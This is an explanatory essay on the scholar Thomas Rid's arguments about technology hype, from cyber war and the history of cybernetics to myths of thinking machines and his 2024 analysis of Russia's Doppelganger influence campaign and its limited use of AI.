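# Thomas Rid on machine hype and artificial intelligence

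## Who is Thomas Rid, and why did a scholar of war come to study claims about machines?

Thomas Rid is a German political scientist who studies information technology in conflict and the claims people make about it. Much of his work concerns hype, meaning claims about a technology's benefits or dangers that go beyond the evidence. He took up the subject in the debate over cyber war, then wrote a history of cybernetics, the postwar science of control and communication in animals and machines. He has compared the excitement over cybernetics in the 1940s with the excitement over artificial intelligence (AI).

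Rid was a professor in the Department of War Studies at King's College London from 2011 to 2016. He then moved to Johns Hopkins University's School of Advanced International Studies in Washington, where, according to his website, he is Professor of Strategic Studies and founding director of the Alperovitch Institute for Cybersecurity Studies. His relevant books are *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2013), *Rise of the Machines* (2016), a history of cybernetics, and *Active Measures* (2020), a history of disinformation. He returned to the subject of disinformation in 2024.

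### The case against "cyber war"

In 1993 a report from RAND, a US research institute with close ties to the military, said cyber war was coming. Rid answered it in an article, *Cyber War Will Not Take Place*, which appeared online in October 2011 and in print in February 2012, and then in a book in 2013. He argued in the article that cyber war had never happened, was not happening at the time, and was unlikely to happen in the future.

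Whether that is right depends on what counts as war. Rid took his definition from Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general who described war as an act of force to compel an enemy to do our will, and drew three conditions from it. An act of war must be potentially lethal. It must be instrumental, meaning that it is a means of making the other side give way. And it must have a political purpose, which for Rid also implies that one side eventually claims the act or is blamed for it. An attack through malicious code is cyber war only if it meets all three conditions by itself. Code that helps an air force bomb a city is part of ordinary war, and Rid never denied that this could happen.

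He then went through the known attacks case by case and found none that passed. Rid argued that they were new versions of three old activities. Sabotage is a deliberate attempt to weaken or destroy an economic or military system, and it mainly targets things rather than people. Espionage is the theft of secrets, and subversion is the undermining of an established authority. The book, as quoted in a review in LSE's *Book Review*, describes political cyber offences as "neither common crime nor common war". Of Rid's three claims, the one about the future is the least secure, since a record that ran only to 2011 could not settle what code might do later. Rid wrote "unlikely" there, which is much weaker than the title.

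The break-in at the film studio Sony Pictures in late 2014 makes a convenient test, because people at the time did call it war. According to Defense One's *Worrying About Cyber War Is Making Us Less Safe* (2014), the intruders took an estimated 100 terabytes of data and leaked unreleased films along with employees' records and messages. Investigators pointed to North Korea, and one prominent American website declared that the first cyber war had begun. If North Korea was behind it, the attack could well have been political, and it could have been instrumental too, as a way of putting pressure on the studio. But copying and publishing files is not the kind of act that kills people, so the attack fails the first condition. The theft was espionage, and the leaking looks more like subversion. (That verdict follows from Rid's test, which he published before the break-in.)

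Stuxnet, malicious code discovered in 2010, is a harder case because it physically damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, apparently for reasons of state. Under Rid's scheme it is sabotage because it was aimed at things, but that may not be enough to rule out calling it war.

John Stone (2012), who taught in the same department as Rid, accused him in *Cyber War Will Take Place!* of failing to distinguish between force, violence and lethality. Clausewitz's word *Gewalt* can mean either force or violence, and Stone read it as physical force, the capacity to cause physical change. Force can produce violence, but violence includes damage to objects, so it need not kill anyone. Stone's example was two American air raids in 1943 on Schweinfurt, the Bavarian town where Germany made nearly all its ball bearings. The raids killed 203 and 276 people on the ground, deaths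 that were foreseen but incidental because the bombers were targeting the factories. Stone reasoned that defining war as killing people and sabotage as breaking things has a consequence few people would accept, which is that Schweinfurt was sabotage, along with much of the Western way of war, which has long tried to destroy equipment in order to spare lives.

The example is a weaker objection to Rid than Stone supposed. Rid required only that an act of war be potentially or actually lethal for some participants on at least one side. The two Schweinfurt raids killed 479 people on the ground, so they easily meet that condition, whatever the bombers intended. But Stone is right that an attack can be both sabotage and an act of war, as Schweinfurt was. Calling an attack sabotage therefore does not show that it was not also an act of war, and the lethality condition needs a defense on its own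 merits.

Stone also answered an objection that Rid had not raised, that typing on a keyboard hardly looks like force. He replied that a stiletto slid between the ribs takes little force either, because the blade concentrates it on a tiny point. Technology can turn a small force into a great deal of violence, he argued, and code might do the same. He also observed that even if every past act of war was eventually attributed, a future one might not be. Stone and Rid disagreed far more about how to define war than about what was likely to happen. Stone's opening line was "Cyber war will take place! Well perhaps not", and he claimed only that cyber war was possible.

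Rid's forecast has held up fairly well. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 came with cyber attacks, but they accompanied missiles and tanks, which is the supporting role that Rid allowed for. His objection to the vocabulary had less success. Handler, Schroeder and Herr (2021) reported in *Cyber Security as Counter-Terrorism* that a senior US Justice Department official had described ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, as a potential "cyber weapon of mass destruction". Shortly afterwards, criminals seeking a ransom hacked and disabled the Colonial Pipeline, a major American fuel line. The attack met neither Rid's political condition for war nor his lethal one. Some scholars have meanwhile moved to other terms. The University of Cincinnati's *Publications and Media* page lists a 2026 book by Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett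 with "persistence" and "campaigning" in its title.

### What hype costs, and who gains

Rid's fullest account of why the word matters is a paper he wrote with Robert M. Lee, then a cyber-warfare officer in the US Air Force. *OMG Cyber! Thirteen Reasons Why Hype Makes for Bad Policy* (Lee and Rid, 2014) begins with the people who benefit from alarm. Security firms sell products against a frightening threat, contractors win government money, and the armed services compete for a larger share of the budget. The White House can push lawmakers to act, journalists sell copy, and academics get quoted. None of these people has to lie, since each gains a little from overstating the danger and no one in particular bears the consequences.

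The harm from hype comes later and is harder to see. At the time, the Pentagon was cutting more than $75 billion over two years while its cyber budget grew, so managers had good reason to relabel threatened programmes as "cyber". Soon nobody could say what the word excluded. A former Pentagon comptroller admitted to a "gray area" in what the cyber budget counted. The larger budget did not guarantee skilled staff, either. An Air Force cyber operator went on missions after nine months of formal training, compared with at least two years for a pilot, and only about one military instructor in ten had ever taken part in a real operation. In private industry, attention could be worth more than a working product. When the security company FireEye announced that it was buying a rival, Mandiant, its shares rose by more than 38 per cent.

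Lee and Rid thought the effects on foreign policy were worse. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, NATO's supreme commander, General Philip Breedlove, said that cyber attacks had helped to cut off Ukraine's forces on the peninsula from their command. He gave no details, and Lee and Rid found no public evidence that such attacks had played a significant part. NATO then declared that its collective defence clause covered cyber attacks, without saying how serious an attack would have to be or how it would respond. Officials in Brussels told Lee and Rid that the real purpose was to make smaller members spend more on defence. Lee and Rid saw this as escalation for the sake of a budget argument, and thought it taught Moscow that cyber attacks mattered.

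This evidence is uneven. The training figures and the share price are concrete, but other points rest on private conversations, and the example of teams filling vacancies with unqualified staff is hypothetical. Careerism and empty slide presentations are also problems in large bureaucracies that have nothing to do with computers. Lee and Rid made no comparison that would separate the harm hype does from the harm any sudden influx of money would do. Their article is best read as an informed insider's complaint that gives a plausible account of how hype does harm.

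Rid accepted that the attacks were real. Lee and Rid stated that cyber espionage takes place on a major scale, and they opened with thefts of customers' card data from American retailers, one of which affected as many as 40 million people. In Schneier on Security's *Book Review* (2013), Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, wrote that Rid does not argue that war will stay out of cyberspace, only that cyberspace has a more limited role in war than the alarmists suggest. Rid objected to calling this conflict war because the label hides the real problem. In *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2013), he argued that talk of war and winning distracts from non-violent confrontation, which may come to rival or even replace violence.

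A case from 2014 shows the difference this can make. That May, the US Justice Department indicted five members of a Chinese army unit for stealing industrial secrets, and their wanted posters were seen around the world. Lee and Rid accepted that the spying had happened but doubted that Beijing had directed all of it. The targets looked too specific for senior officials to have chosen, and they thought it highly likely that state-owned companies were passing requests to idle army hackers through personal connections. If so, the thefts were a sign of corruption and weak control, and Lee and Rid believed that saying this would have embarrassed Beijing more than the posters did. Their explanation was an inference, but people who picture an enemy army on the march tend not to consider it.

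### Wiener, feedback and the anti-aircraft gun

Lee and Rid ended their article by describing the cyber debate in engineering terms. Political opponents, editors, peer reviewers and business rivals are supposed to provide negative feedback, which keeps a system steady, by correcting one another's exaggerations. In the cyber debate, each exaggeration instead encouraged the next. Engineers call this positive feedback, and it drives a machine towards overheating and finally a crash. Lee and Rid predicted that the bubble would eventually pop, though the 2021 talk of mass destruction suggests that it was slow to do so.

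These ideas belong to cybernetics. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, named the field in a 1948 book, taking the word from the Greek for steersman. *Norbert Wiener*, in The New York Review of Books, describes the steersman as guiding a frail ship between rocks in a storm. Rid calls cybernetics "a general theory of machines", a phrase quoted in *Gary N. Lines reviews 'Rise of the Machines'*. The field's central idea is the feedback loop, in which a system's output returns to it as input and changes what it does next. For example, a steersman turns the rudder, sees where the bow points, and turns the rudder again.

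Wiener came to the idea through air defence. During the German bombing of Britain in 1940, gunners had to hit aircraft that kept moving while the shell was in the air. A bomber at 400 kilometres an hour covers more than two kilometres in 20 seconds, so the gunner had to aim at where the aircraft was going to be. Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a machine to predict that position. Pickering explains in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the machine was meant to take tracking data on the aircraft's path so far and extend that path over the time the shell needed to arrive.

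A pilot under fire is hard to predict because he sees shells bursting and changes course, then looks again and corrects. The gunner below does much the same, watching where the last shell burst and adjusting aim to reduce the miss. Both are in negative feedback loops, in which each correction is meant to reduce an error. Wiener's machine never managed to predict a pilot's behaviour over those 20 seconds, as Danny Steed notes in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing The Rise of the Machines*. But the attempt led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour in general as closing the gap between how things are and a goal. The historian of science Peter Galison, interviewed by Najafi (2003), has traced how Wiener first saw the predictor as a model of an enemy pilot and later as a model of human feedback systems in general, including the body's sense of its own position.

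Other attempts to automate air defence did better than the more ambitious project of predicting a human being, which came to nothing. Machines took over much of the gunners' work. Drawing on Rid's history, Heather Venable reports in The Strategy Bridge's *From Platforms to Control* that the crew of an anti-aircraft battery fell from about twenty people to three or four by the end of the war. By then the guns were firing at V-1s, pilotless German flying bombs that flew a predictable course. Rid called this the first battle of the robots.

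Wiener's book was a surprise bestseller, and cybernetics reached the cover of *Time*. In *Prospect*, Will Self quotes Rid's judgement that cybernetics had already peaked as serious scholarship by 1970, though its ideas had shaped control engineering, game theory and AI.

### How Rid came to write the history

Rid explained his move from war to cybernetics in an interview with Kaitlin Lavinder of The Cipher Brief, a national-security news site, soon after the 2016 US election. People kept introducing him as "the cyber expert", and some asked where the word "cyber" came from. The description made him uncomfortable, and he decided he should either drop the "annoying prefix" or look properly into its history.

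The usual story was that the science-fiction writer William Gibson had started the use of "cyber" in the early 1980s. Gibson liked to recall that "cyberspace" had pleased him because it "meant absolutely nothing" (quoted in Memex's *The long history of 'cyber'*). Rid went back to Gibson's 1982 story "Burning Chrome" and found it full of things "cybernetic", a word already fashionable in the counterculture of the time. So he kept going back, decade by decade, until he reached Wiener in the early 1940s.

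Rid told Lavinder that he had at first expected to be much more critical, to "almost deconstruct" the concept and be done with it. Then he presented the material to a group of computer scientists and engineers. To his surprise, they liked the history, and he decided to "just do it properly". The resulting book, *Rise of the Machines*, follows seven separate stories about cybernetics and the myths people built on it.

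## What does Rid mean by a cybernetic myth, and how does it apply to AI?

In Rid's history, a cybernetic myth is a recurring story about what machines will become. It shapes what people do whether or not it comes true. Myths are usually about the distant past, but the ones in *Rise of the Machines* (2016) are about a time roughly twenty years ahead. Rid writes that people present these stories as "a hard fact that hasn't happened yet" rather than as fiction or prediction (quoted by Heather Venable in The Strategy Bridge).

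A forecast for twenty years out has time to change, unlike a forecast for next year, which can fail while everyone still remembers it. In his last chapter, "Fall of the Machines", Rid wrote that the myth "simply shifts its shape and escapes again into the future", as Danny Steed quotes him in The Strategy Bridge. A myth is more than a falsehood mainly because its tellers keep it alive against the evidence by moving the date or changing what they promised.

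A myth may also turn out to be largely right. In Venable's summary, one of the book's main arguments is that much of the imagined technology will arrive, but later than people expect. Rid warned early in the book that a myth can be a "way out" or a "trap". An engineer may need a picture of the finished machine to start building it, but the same picture can hide how far off the machine is. According to the Los Angeles Review of Books, Rid drew here on the German philosopher Hans Blumenberg and concluded that people need to rewrite the myth of the machine, which suggests he did not expect them to do without one.

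### How the exaggeration starts

In his interview with Lavinder in late 2016, Rid gave his plainest account of how such stories begin. When a technology is new, he said, people see it "in a very low-resolution way". They can make out what it might do in general but not the details, where the faults are. "We can't see the blue screen of death yet," he said, referring to the screen Windows shows when it crashes. With no faults in view, the technology seems able to change everything. But he added that this early phase also produces the most daring ideas and the most impact.

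Fear starts in the same way. Rid told Lavinder that people exaggerate both the benefits and the risks of a technology at once, and that he considered this inherent in new technologies, especially computers, networks and encryption. His explanation accounts for this well, because a fault that would stop a machine from running a factory would probably also stop it from running a war, so someone who can't see the fault will overestimate both the benefits and the danger. The German title of his book *Rise of the Machines* (2016), which his web page for the book gives as *Maschinendämmerung*, suits the point because *Dämmerung* can mean either dawn or dusk.

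But low resolution ought to be temporary. By 1970 engineers had seen many computers fail, and Lavinder asked why the idea still captured people seven decades on. Rid answered that cybernetics has "huge seductive power", which more or less restates the question. His example of the machine as a metaphor for human beings and whole societies helps more.

The metaphor came from the science itself. Wiener, Bigelow and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth wrote an early paper, "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology", which the Los Angeles Review of Books calls one of the founding documents of cybernetics. They granted that animals and machines look very different to a physiologist, since animals contain large, complex protein molecules and machines are mostly metal, but they compared only behaviour. Both animals and machines take in impulses from outside and act on them, so in that respect they differ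 in arrangement, not in kind. The English psychiatrist Ross Ashby applied the idea to the brain in 1948, in a line that Kirkus quotes in its review of *Rise of the Machines*: "The brain is not a thinking machine, it is an acting machine."

Because cybernetic theory ignores what a system is made of, it can be applied as easily to a brain, a company or a planet as to a gun. The low resolution was therefore partly deliberate. The founders of cybernetics left out detail to see what different systems had in common, and learning more about how computers crash would not have restored that detail. Rid did not say this to Lavinder, but it fills the gap in his explanation.

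### Air defence

In the 1950s the US Air Force set out to automate North America's defence against nuclear attack with a system called the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, or SAGE. According to Steed, the plan was to log the course, speed, altitude and position of every flight over the continent, using long-range radars, airborne radars and patrol ships. Within 60 seconds, computers would process the data and display it to operators, who would send up aircraft kept fuelled and ready.

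The Air Force did build SAGE, which Rid called the largest data transmission network the world had ever seen, but it was only ever partly automated. *Digging into the Archeology of the Future* (Kirschenbaum, 2016) describes its consoles, which had a round display and a light-gun that the operator used much like a mouse. They also had a built-in ashtray and cigarette lighter, because someone had to sit there for hours.

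The attack never came, so nobody found out whether SAGE could have stopped one. Steed thinks this allowed the myth of certainty to survive. That seems right, but it makes SAGE an odd example of a failed promise. It is better described as a working network with a promise that no one could check.

### Thinking machines

Forecasts about thinking machines did worse. Lines recounts from the book that *Time* magazine declared Wiener a prophet of the second industrial revolution. The idea, as Rid put it, was that "control mechanisms would replace human brains", as engines had replaced human muscle in the first revolution. The Christian Science Monitor's *Thomas Rid on the 'Rise of the Machines'* (2016) quotes Rid as saying on a podcast in October 2016 that the pioneers expected very early on to build machines as intelligent as people.

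Their results were modest. Around 1950 Ashby presented the Homeostat, which one admirer described as the closest thing to a synthetic human brain that anyone had yet designed. All it did was adjust itself until it was stable again whenever something disturbed it. Kirschenbaum remarks that Ashby had engineered a machine to do exactly nothing. The Homeostat was a long way from a brain, but the remark is a little unfair, since the machine did demonstrate feedback.

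The forecasts grew anyway. In the early 1960s the writer Alice Mary Hilton predicted a "cyberculture" in which "all the plows pull themselves and the fried chickens fly right onto the plates". General Electric's engineers in Schenectady, New York, built unsuccessful prototypes of robot weapons. Meanwhile, according to Kirkus Reviews, the computers of the period had less power than an iPhone and were used to run payrolls and track Soviet aircraft.

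But clerks used to do payrolls by hand, so a computer that ran a payroll had taken over some mental work, as Hilton and others had predicted. Their forecast was wrong more about the speed and scale of the change than about its direction. Venable finds this pattern in the book.

### Hubbard and the programmable mind

L. Ron Hubbard, the science-fiction writer who founded Scientology, read Wiener's book and took the metaphor literally. Rid told Lavinder that Hubbard was fascinated by the idea that the brain could work like a mechanical system that someone could reprogram and give a purpose. Hubbard promised this in *Dianetics* (1950), which presented his method of therapy and later became one of the founding documents of the Church of Scientology.

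This promise didn't depend on any engineering project, so no crash could count against it. Others extended the metaphor. The anthropologist Gregory Bateson treated a man, his tool and his surroundings as one system, and by the late 1960s the Californian counterculture had adopted the idea that the whole planet was one. Stewart Brand spread this idea through the *Whole Earth Catalog*, a directory of tools and books that itself ran on feedback, because he kept revising it in response to readers. Rid summed up the range of these hopes in a sentence that Kirschenbaum quotes: "Cybernetics promised to guide stray missiles to targets and lost minds to exaltation."

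### Virtual reality

Virtual reality is Rid's clearest example of one device inspiring both hope and fear. He told Lavinder that helmet-mounted displays appeared at the same time in Silicon Valley and at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio, in the late 1970s and early 1980s. The Californians wanted to use them for self-discovery, while the Air Force wanted to make its fighter aircraft more effective weapons.

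Air Force pilots faced more information than they could sort through. Air Force engineers created a computer-generated "virtual space", separate from the physical one, that presented the information in a form a person could take in quickly. Pilots who used a later version doubled their kill ratio, according to Rid's account in Venable, who sees the F-35 fighter's $400,000 helmet as a descendant. The officer in charge of a related helmet, the Agile Eye, said he had hired the industrial designers who did Darth Vader's.

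The grander promise of virtual reality produced fewer results. The National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, warned internally that "laymen are beginning to expect science fiction capabilities and not scientific capabilities" from the technology. Yet the idea of cyberspace as a new frontier spread far beyond virtual reality headsets. Grady (2016), in *Rise of the Machines*, quotes Rid's conclusion that privacy activists on the West Coast saw it as a space of freedom and the defence establishment on the East Coast as a space of war. Rid saw the same double origin in public-key encryption, which lets strangers exchange secret messages. Californian academics and intelligence agencies both invented it. He told Lavinder that this came a couple of years after virtual reality, but it actually came earlier, since a British intelligence officer had found the method in the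 early 1970s.

### What Rid said about AI in 2016

Rid himself compared cybernetics with AI, telling Lavinder, "Like AI and cybersecurity today, cybernetics captured the imagination of a lot of people." He was comparing how the public received the two fields, not making a claim about how AI works or where its limits are. In the 1940s the computer had only just been invented, the idea that a machine could be intelligent or do complex calculations by itself was new, and the subject reached the front pages.

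On the podcast, Rid also claimed that AI descends from cybernetics. The Christian Science Monitor quotes him as calling the singularity, the point at which machines become more intelligent than humans, "a cybernetics idea from the 1960s". He was probably thinking of the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote about such machines in 1965. Rid spoke of a "permanent temptation to project our hopes and our fears into our machines", and said that knowing about the earlier failures would help people avoid repeating them.

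If people have received AI much as they received cybernetics, they should expect some exaggeration and look for the missing detail. If AI's central ideas came from cybernetics, particular mistakes may have come with them, such as treating the brain as a machine that someone can copy. Rid's remarks suggest he believed both claims. But an old idea can still be correct, so we can't infer much about whether the singularity will happen from the age of the idea.

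Kirkus Reviews goes further and reports that Rid "deplores" people who regularly predict that computers will surpass the human brain, though the verb is the reviewer's. In the remarks quoted from the interview and the podcast, Rid does not call such machines impossible or predict when they will arrive. Nor does he discuss the danger of superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far better than the best humans at almost all intellectual tasks. Anyone who uses his history to argue that superintelligence is a myth is drawing an inference from it.

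The same is largely true of autonomous machines, meaning machines that select and carry out actions without a human directing each step. Rid called the wartime guns and the V-1s they shot down "autonomous," though loosely, since a V-1 did not select its own actions. Zeynep Tufekci wrote in her New York Times review that the book reaches the "looming dangers of autonomous warfare" in the present, but the phrase is hers, not Rid's. We can again only infer how far the myth explains today's fears about such weapons.

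### Do the cases form one story?

Reviewers liked the book but disagreed about what it argues. Rid called his seven narratives "distinct" in the preface, which Grady quotes, and Venable found no overpowering thesis in them. Steed saw the warning against myths of certainty as the central argument, and worried that Rid pressed it so hard that he sounded cynical about machines that had achieved a good deal.

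In Kirschenbaum's view, Rid presents cybernetics as a master narrative for the twentieth century and beyond, and builds each episode on the same contrast between utopia and dystopia. Rid wrote near the end of the book that the machines were "utopian and dystopian at once, although most of the time optimism dominated". Kirschenbaum's best example is a model of mainframe that ran both the WELL, Brand's online community, and the consoles for Minuteman nuclear missiles. The only difference was that the WELL's had a handmade wooden cabinet.

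Kirschenbaum complained that Rid overstated how new his findings were, since Fred Turner, Katherine Hayles, Paul Edwards and others had already covered much of the same material. He also took Rid to be suggesting that the real danger is the myth of machines taking over, and objected that Rid may be repeating that myth in a book that moves through automation and culture and ends with war.

In his Prospect review, *Rise of the Machines* (2016), Will Self called tracing so many devices back to cybernetics a crude and implausible view of human inventiveness. He pointed out that other recent books about digital technology hardly mentioned the subject. Self saw cybernetics as a system for producing visions, releasing them into the world and correcting them according to how people responded, rather than as a theory that made inventions possible.

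Self is persuasive about the hardware. The Air Force would have needed a better helmet whether or not Wiener had written a book, and the link from Wiener to Hubbard, who read him, is much firmer than any link from Wiener to the cockpit. But this objection does not refute Rid's account of myth, because people might tell the same kind of story about technologies with separate origins. Separate origins would even strengthen the account in one respect, since seven unrelated technologies would be better evidence of a general habit than seven offshoots of one idea.

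The historian Ronald Kline offers another explanation of why cybernetics faded, which the Los Angeles Review of Books discusses alongside Rid's. Kline thinks the field faded partly because of its success, as words such as "feedback" and "information" passed into ordinary speech and no longer seemed to belong to it. Its links with science fiction and the counterculture also put off other scholars. On this view, a field can disappear while its ideas thrive, so its decline is a poor measure of whether it achieved what its proponents promised.

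### AI as a myth in its own right

Ballatore and Natale (2023), in *Technological failures, controversies and the myth of AI*, apply a similar notion of myth to AI. They define a technological myth as a set of beliefs that becomes pervasive in a society and has real effects there, whether or not the beliefs are true. They list five beliefs behind the myth of the thinking machine: that thought reduces to calculation with symbols, that the brain is equivalent to a computer, that a thinking machine is feasible in the near future, that computer scientists are heroes about to build it, and that computers will eventually surpass humans in every field.

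Rid would recognise most of this list. The first two beliefs are versions of his machine metaphor, and the "near future" serves the same purpose as his twenty years. The disagreement is over the effect of failure. Rid's low-resolution account suggests that enthusiasm should cool as the faults become visible. Historians often describe AI that way, as a series of summers and winters. After 1974 the main funders cut back, and for about a decade many researchers called their work machine learning or pattern recognition instead of "AI".

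Ballatore and Natale think the cycle is misleading. They found both critics and enthusiasts in popular science magazines even in the hopeful 1960s, and they argue that the dispute sustains the myth, because people stay interested in whether a machine can think as long as nobody settles the question. Although they grant that AI has far more impressive results, they compare it to parapsychology, the study of supposed psychic powers, where sceptics and believers have sustained each other for decades. More recently, a Google engineer said that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Google denied it, and the argument revived the myth.

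Ballatore and Natale also judged human-level AI to be technically remote. That assessment has dated quickly, but their definition of a myth does not depend on it. Their account fits the idea's long life better than Rid's remark about seduction does. It is also less comfortable for a sceptic because, on their view, a book about the failures of thinking machines helps keep people interested in such machines.

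## What has Rid said about AI since large language models arrived?

Rid has said fairly little in public about large language models, the text-trained AI systems behind ChatGPT and Claude. Most of it concerns influence operations, which are organised, usually covert attempts by a state or its contractors to shape events or opinion in another country. He had already written a history of them, *Active Measures* (2020). In 2024, with elections due in many countries and headlines predicting a wave of AI fakes, he published two articles in *Foreign Affairs* on how worried people should be. Ballatore and Natale thought that arguing about thinking machines keeps the myth of them alive. Rid came to believe something similar about alarm over influence operations, which he thought also helps to pay the operators.

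### Hype and complacency

Rid published "Don't Hype the Disinformation Threat" with Olga Belogolova, Lee Foster and Gavin Wilde in May 2024. They argued that both playing down and exaggerating a foreign influence operation help the people running it. Hendrix (2024) interviewed Rid, Belogolova and Wilde in *Don't Hype Disinfo, Say Disinfo Experts*. Rid explained in the interview that people who are unaware of such operations are easier to influence. But people who see Moscow behind every protest have also stopped going by evidence, and courts, scientists and reporters can't do their work unless the public agrees that it can trust certain facts.

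Rid thought Americans had almost completely ignored Russian interference before the November 2016 election, then overstated it about a year later. He put the turning point at the indictment of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company whose staff posed as Americans on social media. Many people took the indictment to mean that the company had shaped the election result.

AI was a small part of this discussion. Belogolova, who had worked on influence operations at Meta, told Hendrix that one reason for writing the article, which Rid co-wrote, was a run of headlines about a coming "information apocalypse", with AI as a particular cause. She was complaining about the headlines rather than judging what the models could do. Rid did not bring up AI in the conversation.

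He was more interested in older methods. When Hendrix asked whether social media companies were ready for the 2024 elections, Rid called the focus on platforms a distraction. He said the more important operations of 2016 were hacks and leaks, in which Russian intelligence stole Democrats' emails and made them public. Belogolova added that a Stanford study had found that the leaks got little attention on social media until journalists covered them.

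Rid also described how a journalist had pressed him to agree that one Russian operation was a clear success. The operation involved a false story, repeated by a member of Congress, that advisers to Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought two yachts for $75 million. Rid declined, and the journalist published the claim anyway. Rid then searched Twitter and within two minutes found several posts from before Russian operators took up the story. The posts are good evidence that the operators did not invent the rumour, but they don't show whether the operators spread it further than it would have gone by itself.

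Most of this repeats what Rid had said about cyber war. He even gave up on the word "disinformation", which he called "effectively useless", much as he had objected to "cyber". But he now put more weight on complacency. In 2014 he and Lee had given thirteen reasons against hype. Ten years later some American politicians and commentators were dismissing disinformation as a hoax. Rid called some of them "somewhat unhinged" and took care to say that they too were helping the adversary.

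### One memo in 3,000 files

His second article that year, "The Lies Russia Tells Itself", was about Doppelganger, a campaign that began in the summer of 2022. The Social Design Agency, a Russian contractor, worked with another firm, Struktura, to copy the websites of news outlets including the *Washington Post*, *Der Spiegel* and Fox. Each copy's web address differed slightly from the real one, for example in its ending. Most links on the copied page led to the genuine site, but one story was planted and slanted events in Russia's favour. Staff then posted comments on social media to draw readers to it.

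Rid thought the Social Design Agency's work was less ambitious than the Soviet operations he had studied. Soviet officers tried to fool real journalists, because a forgery that got into *Der Spiegel* reached all of its readers. The agency copied journalists' names and pages, so it had to find its own readers, and it found very few.

In mid-August 2024 an anonymous source gave about 3,000 of the agency's internal files to the Munich newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and the Estonian news site Delfi. Rid saw the files because a German journalist asked him for historical context. In early September the US Justice Department released some of the same material in an affidavit, as part of an effort to take down Doppelganger's websites. Rid discussed both sets of documents that October in an interview, *Making Sense of the Doppelganger Disinformation Operation, with Thomas Rid* (Jurecic, Rid and Patja,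 2024).

In its press release, the Justice Department accused Russia of relying on "cutting edge AI" to sow disinformation. Rid expected the files to contain some record of this but found only one example. In a June 2023 memo, someone told staff to run memes through ChatGPT in the styles of Monet, Gauguin and Kandinsky. The writer also listed Midjourney, an image generator, and approved of cartoons. Rid thought it remarkable that the agency wanted its pictures to look more like art, when many people had worried about deepfakes, which are fabricated images or recordings that pass for real.

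He told Jurecic that the press release "wasn't factually wrong", since the agency had used some AI, but not in the ways a lot of people feared. He didn't know why the department had stressed AI so much, beyond it being "a hot new thing".

Rid added two caveats to the story of the memo. He expected almost anyone in the business to use AI in some form, and he assumed that the agency had used it for some of its text. He also thought this would be very hard to prove. OpenAI can compare a suspicious comment with its own logs, but those logs don't help if another company's model produced the text, and a comment of a sentence or two gives an investigator little evidence.

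Rid concluded from the agency's own records that people did the work manually. After posting a comment, staff usually took a screenshot and filed it. The gaps between posting and screenshot varied as they would if a person were doing both, and the staff made mistakes.

The irregular gaps between timestamps are convincing evidence that people, rather than a network of bots, posted the comments, but much weaker evidence that people wrote them. An employee who pasted in a comment from ChatGPT would leave the same irregular gaps as one who had written it.

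Finding only one memo is also hard to interpret. Rid considered the agency so careless in its records that he would not accept even its own claims of success as proof, and it could easily have used AI without writing it down. Someone also seems to have removed information about American targets before leaking the files. But the agency was desperate to impress its clients and would surely have boasted about anything sophisticated it had built with AI. On balance, the files support Rid's claim that AI was marginal to this contractor's work up to the summer of 2024. That claim is much narrower than his 2016 comparison of AI with cybernetics, and better supported.

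### How fear pays

The files held far more about publicity than about AI. One spreadsheet listed 163 press reports about the agency's work. In some internal reports, the agency boasted that it had been exposed, and only then gave figures for what it had done. It also made a promotional video for the Russian presidential administration. The video's first sentence mentioned the exposure and "Doppelganger", the investigators' name for the campaign. Rid concluded that the agency's most important audience was its client, the Kremlin, rather than Germans or Americans.

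Rid described a loop that follows from this. A contractor runs a cheap campaign that few people notice. Researchers and journalists expose it in alarmed terms, and the contractor shows the coverage to its funders as proof that the campaign works. The funders pay for more. Other contractors and governments see how frightened the target country is and start their own campaigns, which gives the researchers more to expose. "We think there's a huge threat, therefore there actually is a significant threat," Rid told Jurecic. He called this a "constructivist feedback loop", after the school of international relations which holds that shared beliefs help to make political reality.

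The positive feedback that Lee and Rid described in 2014 stayed inside the Western debate. In the 2024 loop, exaggerating the threat leads the adversary to spend more on it, which increases the danger. Lee and Rid had hinted at this when they complained that NATO was teaching Moscow to value cyber attacks. But the 2024 loop changes the argument, because someone who exaggerates this kind of threat may turn out to be partly right.

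To show why a firm might want to be caught, Rid imagined that nobody had ever exposed the two main Russian operations of 2016. The GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, could still have proved its success by pointing to news stories about the emails it leaked from John Podesta, Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman. The Internet Research Agency would have had only its figures for likes and shares, which Rid did not find impressive. He thought the Social Design Agency's figures were slightly better, but that without its exposure it too would have had little to show.

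Rid called the agency "effective" in the sense that a firm of about a hundred people had won a great deal of press attention for the money. He did not mean that it had changed votes. It mostly amplified quarrels that Americans and Germans were already having, and he thought it very hard to separate its contribution from theirs. The files show how the agency sold itself, but they are weaker evidence about why the Kremlin hired it. Officials may have had their own reasons to keep paying, and nobody can compare Doppelganger with similar campaigns that were never exposed.

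The incentives to exaggerate are easier to document. Cold War officers overstated how well they could measure the effect of their operations, and some later admitted doing so for money and promotions. Rid told Hendrix it was unclear whether firms around Moscow or firms around Washington made more from exaggerating to their sponsors. By October he was joking that Washington might be ahead. Reporters assigned to cover disinformation need stories about it, and several privately thanked Rid and his co-authors for giving them something to show an editor who wanted the next big story.

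This repeats the 2014 list of beneficiaries with a new threat, and it has the same limits. Knowing who profits from a warning is a reason to check it, but people can also profit from true warnings. Sceptics can benefit from their position too, since they also get invited onto podcasts. Jurecic herself worried about sliding from this criticism into believing there was nothing there.

Rid still wanted journalists to report on operations, but he suggested that only specialists should hear about some of them, that others deserved a somewhat larger audience, and that a story should reach the front pages only if the operation put somebody at serious risk. He thought it more useful to take away an operator's websites and accounts than to announce how powerful the operator was. He therefore praised the Justice Department for going after Doppelganger's infrastructure but was surprised by its press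 release.

### Influence operations after the leak

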